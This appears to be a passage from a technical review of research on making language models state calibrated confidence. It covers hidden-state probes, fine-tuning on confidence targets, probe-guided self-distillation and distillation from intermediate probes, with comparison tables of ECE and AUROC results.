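In the trained model, a probe on the hidden states around the first marker predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.738, at layer 16. The original model can't be usefully compared at that position because it wrote the marker in only 133 held-out responses, and only three of those were right. A probe on the last token before the answer would have worked for both models.

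### Fine-tuning on confidence targets

Supervised fine-tuning, without rewards, can teach a model to report its uncertainty. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, add hedging phrases to a model's own sampled answers and train it on the result. The method is designed to change the wording of answers but not their distribution, so if it succeeds, repeated sampling would reveal the same uncertainty before and after training.

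In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues found that the uncertainty a model expresses in words follows a single linear feature of its hidden states. This feature is only moderately correlated with how much the meaning of the model's sampled answers varies. This suggests that training could improve how a model reports its uncertainty by linking the feature more closely to that variation, without making either one a better estimate of uncertainty.

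*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) measured probes before training and stated confidence afterwards. In the original Gemma 3 4B, stated confidence ranked answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.554. The entropy of the output probabilities scored 0.701, and linear probes scored from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and token. Cacioli then sampled ten answers per question and used the share of correct ones as the confidence target, on a scale from 5% to 95%.

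The first attempt failed because it used only questions whose most common answer was right. Almost all the targets were high, so the model kept writing high numbers, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. Including the remaining questions raised the AUROC to 0.774. Shuffling the targets among the questions gave 0.501, so the format of the training data doesn't explain the gain. The model trained on all the questions with unshuffled targets wrote almost only 5% and 95%. It was right 22.3% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77.1% of the time when it wrote 95%.

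The new AUROC was still below that of the best probe on the original model, so better reporting of existing evidence would be enough to explain it. Cacioli likewise cautions that a better verbal signal doesn't show a change in the model's underlying capacity. But training also lowered accuracy on the trivia questions from 57.2% to 49.7%, so it affected more than the reporting.

In a follow-up, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), Cacioli used a probe's scores as the targets and tested eight models. In those with 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A figure above 100% could mean that training improved the estimate, or that the model combines its hidden states in ways that a linear probe can't.

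Cacioli also used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Patching worked at the position where the model writes its confidence, but did no better than chance in the middle of the question, and 83% of answers stayed the same. Cacioli interprets this as a routing problem, in which the evidence exists but doesn't reach the stated number. Guo, Gu and colleagues found almost no effect when they patched the confidence digits, and larger effects at random positions in the reasoning. The two studies may have patched different tokens. The hidden state at a digit can't affect that digit, because the model predicts the digit from the token before it.

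### Probe-guided self-distillation

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* uses a probe to label a model's own responses and then trains the model to state the probe's score. The procedure has five steps:

1. A reasoning model, such as Qwen3-14B, writes 20 responses to each of 15,000 trivia questions. Each response ends with an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.
2. A linear probe reads the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer, and estimates the chance that the answer is right.
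3. The researchers overwrite the stated confidence with the probe's score, and change any confidence numbers in the reasoning to match. They leave the answer alone, even if it is wrong.
4. Another language model rejects responses whose wording no longer fits the number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. At most one response per question remains.
5. The researchers fine-tune the model's base version, from before its training as a reasoning model, on 10,000 of these responses.

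In one example, the model names York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score is 0.665, so the training text keeps York but gives a confidence of 66. The tokens "66" are still a hard target, but the number is a soft label for whether the answer is right.

The table compares this method with several alternatives on Qwen3-14B. The new tasks are three other sets of factual questions. *ConfTuner* (2025) is a fine-tuning method that trains the confidence token directly with a squared-error loss on whether the answer was right.

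| Source of the confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Same, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Fine-tuned with the original numbers | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Fine-tuned on measured accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Same, with one average score per question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
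| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe on the original model | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.795 |

Fine-tuning on probe scores reduced the ECE on new tasks from 0.542 to 0.113, and almost none of the gain remained when the researchers kept the original numbers. The fine-tuned model (the student) did not quite match the probe on the original model, as one would expect if it had learned to report the probe's estimate. It also inherited the probe's overconfidence on consistently wrong answers. In a repeat with multiple-choice questions, the original model gave the same wrong answer to some questions regardless of option order, and the probe's average score on these was 0.67. The student's stated confidence on its own set of such questions was 0.69, although only about 6% of its answers to them were right.

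ConfTuner had a higher AUROC than the probe on new tasks, but this is limited evidence of a better estimate. The advantage came entirely from one dataset, where the ConfTuner model answered only about 5% of questions correctly, and the result is from a single training run. Some responses also state a confidence within the reasoning. With ConfTuner, this confidence differed from the final number by more than 20 points in 28.0% of such responses, compared with 0.1% after training on probe scores. ConfTuner seems to have changed the final number without changing the confidence the model states while reasoning.

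**Measured accuracy as the target.** The alternative labels were the share of each question's 20 sampled answers that were right. With ten samples per question, these labels had a typical error of 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the average probe score. But the student trained on them was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.227 on new tasks.

To find out why, the researchers combined the ranking from one kind of label with the values from the other. Labels with the probe's ranking and the measured accuracy values gave an ECE of 0.145 on new tasks, while the reverse combination gave 0.233, so the ranking mattered more. Nearly all the benefit (92% of the difference in Brier score) came from questions that the students answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

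The researchers suggest that a student can learn the probe's ranking because the hidden states already encode it. Measured accuracy also depends on things the hidden states don't encode, which a student can only memorise for each training question. Consistent with this, the correlation between label and stated confidence was 0.920 for probe-based labels and 0.858 for measured accuracy. If fine-tuning easily created new internal estimates, the measured-accuracy labels should have had the advantage, because they are more accurate. This favours the view that the student mainly learned to report an estimate it already had.

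The evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not fit a new probe to the student. The main student also started from the base version, not from the model they had probed. A variant that started from the probed model would be the natural choice for comparing the model before and after training. It reached an ECE of 0.135 and an AUROC of 0.774 on new tasks.

The probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer correctly. Its overall AUROC on the four datasets ranged from 0.705 to 0.948, but among answers to the same question it averaged only 0.650, about the same as counting how often each answer occurred (0.637). When the researchers chose the answer with the highest probe score from 32 answers to each TriviaQA question, they got 77.8% right, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of the questions.

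Giving every response to a question the same average score worked at least as well as scoring each response separately. This is because the student learns to state how likely it is to know the answer to a question, and learns much less about whether a particular answer is right.

### Distillation from intermediate probes

A probe can also supply soft labels for a different, smaller model. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and an 86-million-parameter student. Their probe predicts which answer to a multiple-choice question is correct, whereas a correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer is right.

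For each question, they took the last token's hidden state from all 28 layers of the teacher and joined them into one vector of 100,352 numbers. A small neural network learned to predict the correct option from this vector. The student then trained on a mixture of the probe's soft labels $p^{\text{probe}}$ and the hard label $y$:

$$0.7\,D_{KL}\big(p^{\text{probe}}\,\|\,p\big)+0.3\,H(y,p)$$

The first term used a temperature of 2. The table shows accuracy and average confidence on algebra word problems with five options, in percent.

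| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's output | 44.7 | 74.5 |
| Probe on the teacher's hidden states | 50.3 | 52 |
| Student trained on the teacher's output | 26.6 | 48 |
| Student trained on the probe's output | 29.4 | 35.5 |

The probe was more accurate and much less overconfident than the teacher's output, and the probe's student was less overconfident too. A linear probe was just as accurate on these problems (50.6%), so even a simple probe could extract evidence about the correct option from the teacher's hidden states. The probe's accuracy gain did not carry over to its student, since a student trained only on hard labels reached 29.3%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

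Brown and Russell judge calibration by comparing average confidence with accuracy, which is a weak test. Suppose a model is 80% confident on half the questions and gets 30% of them right, and is 24% confident on the other half and gets 70% right. Its average confidence is 52% and its accuracy is 50%, so it appears well calibrated. But its ECE is 0.48, and it is more confident where it is more often wrong. One would need the AUROC of the student's confidence to tell whether training on the probe's labels helps separate its correct answers from its errors, and a correctness probe on its hidden states to tell whether any improvement extends to them.

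The lower confidence may also come simply from the softer labels. A student's confidence tends to match its teacher's, so any softer labels would probably have made the student less overconfident. Training another student on the teacher's own output, with the logits divided by a fitted temperature, would show how much the hidden states contribute beyond softer labels.
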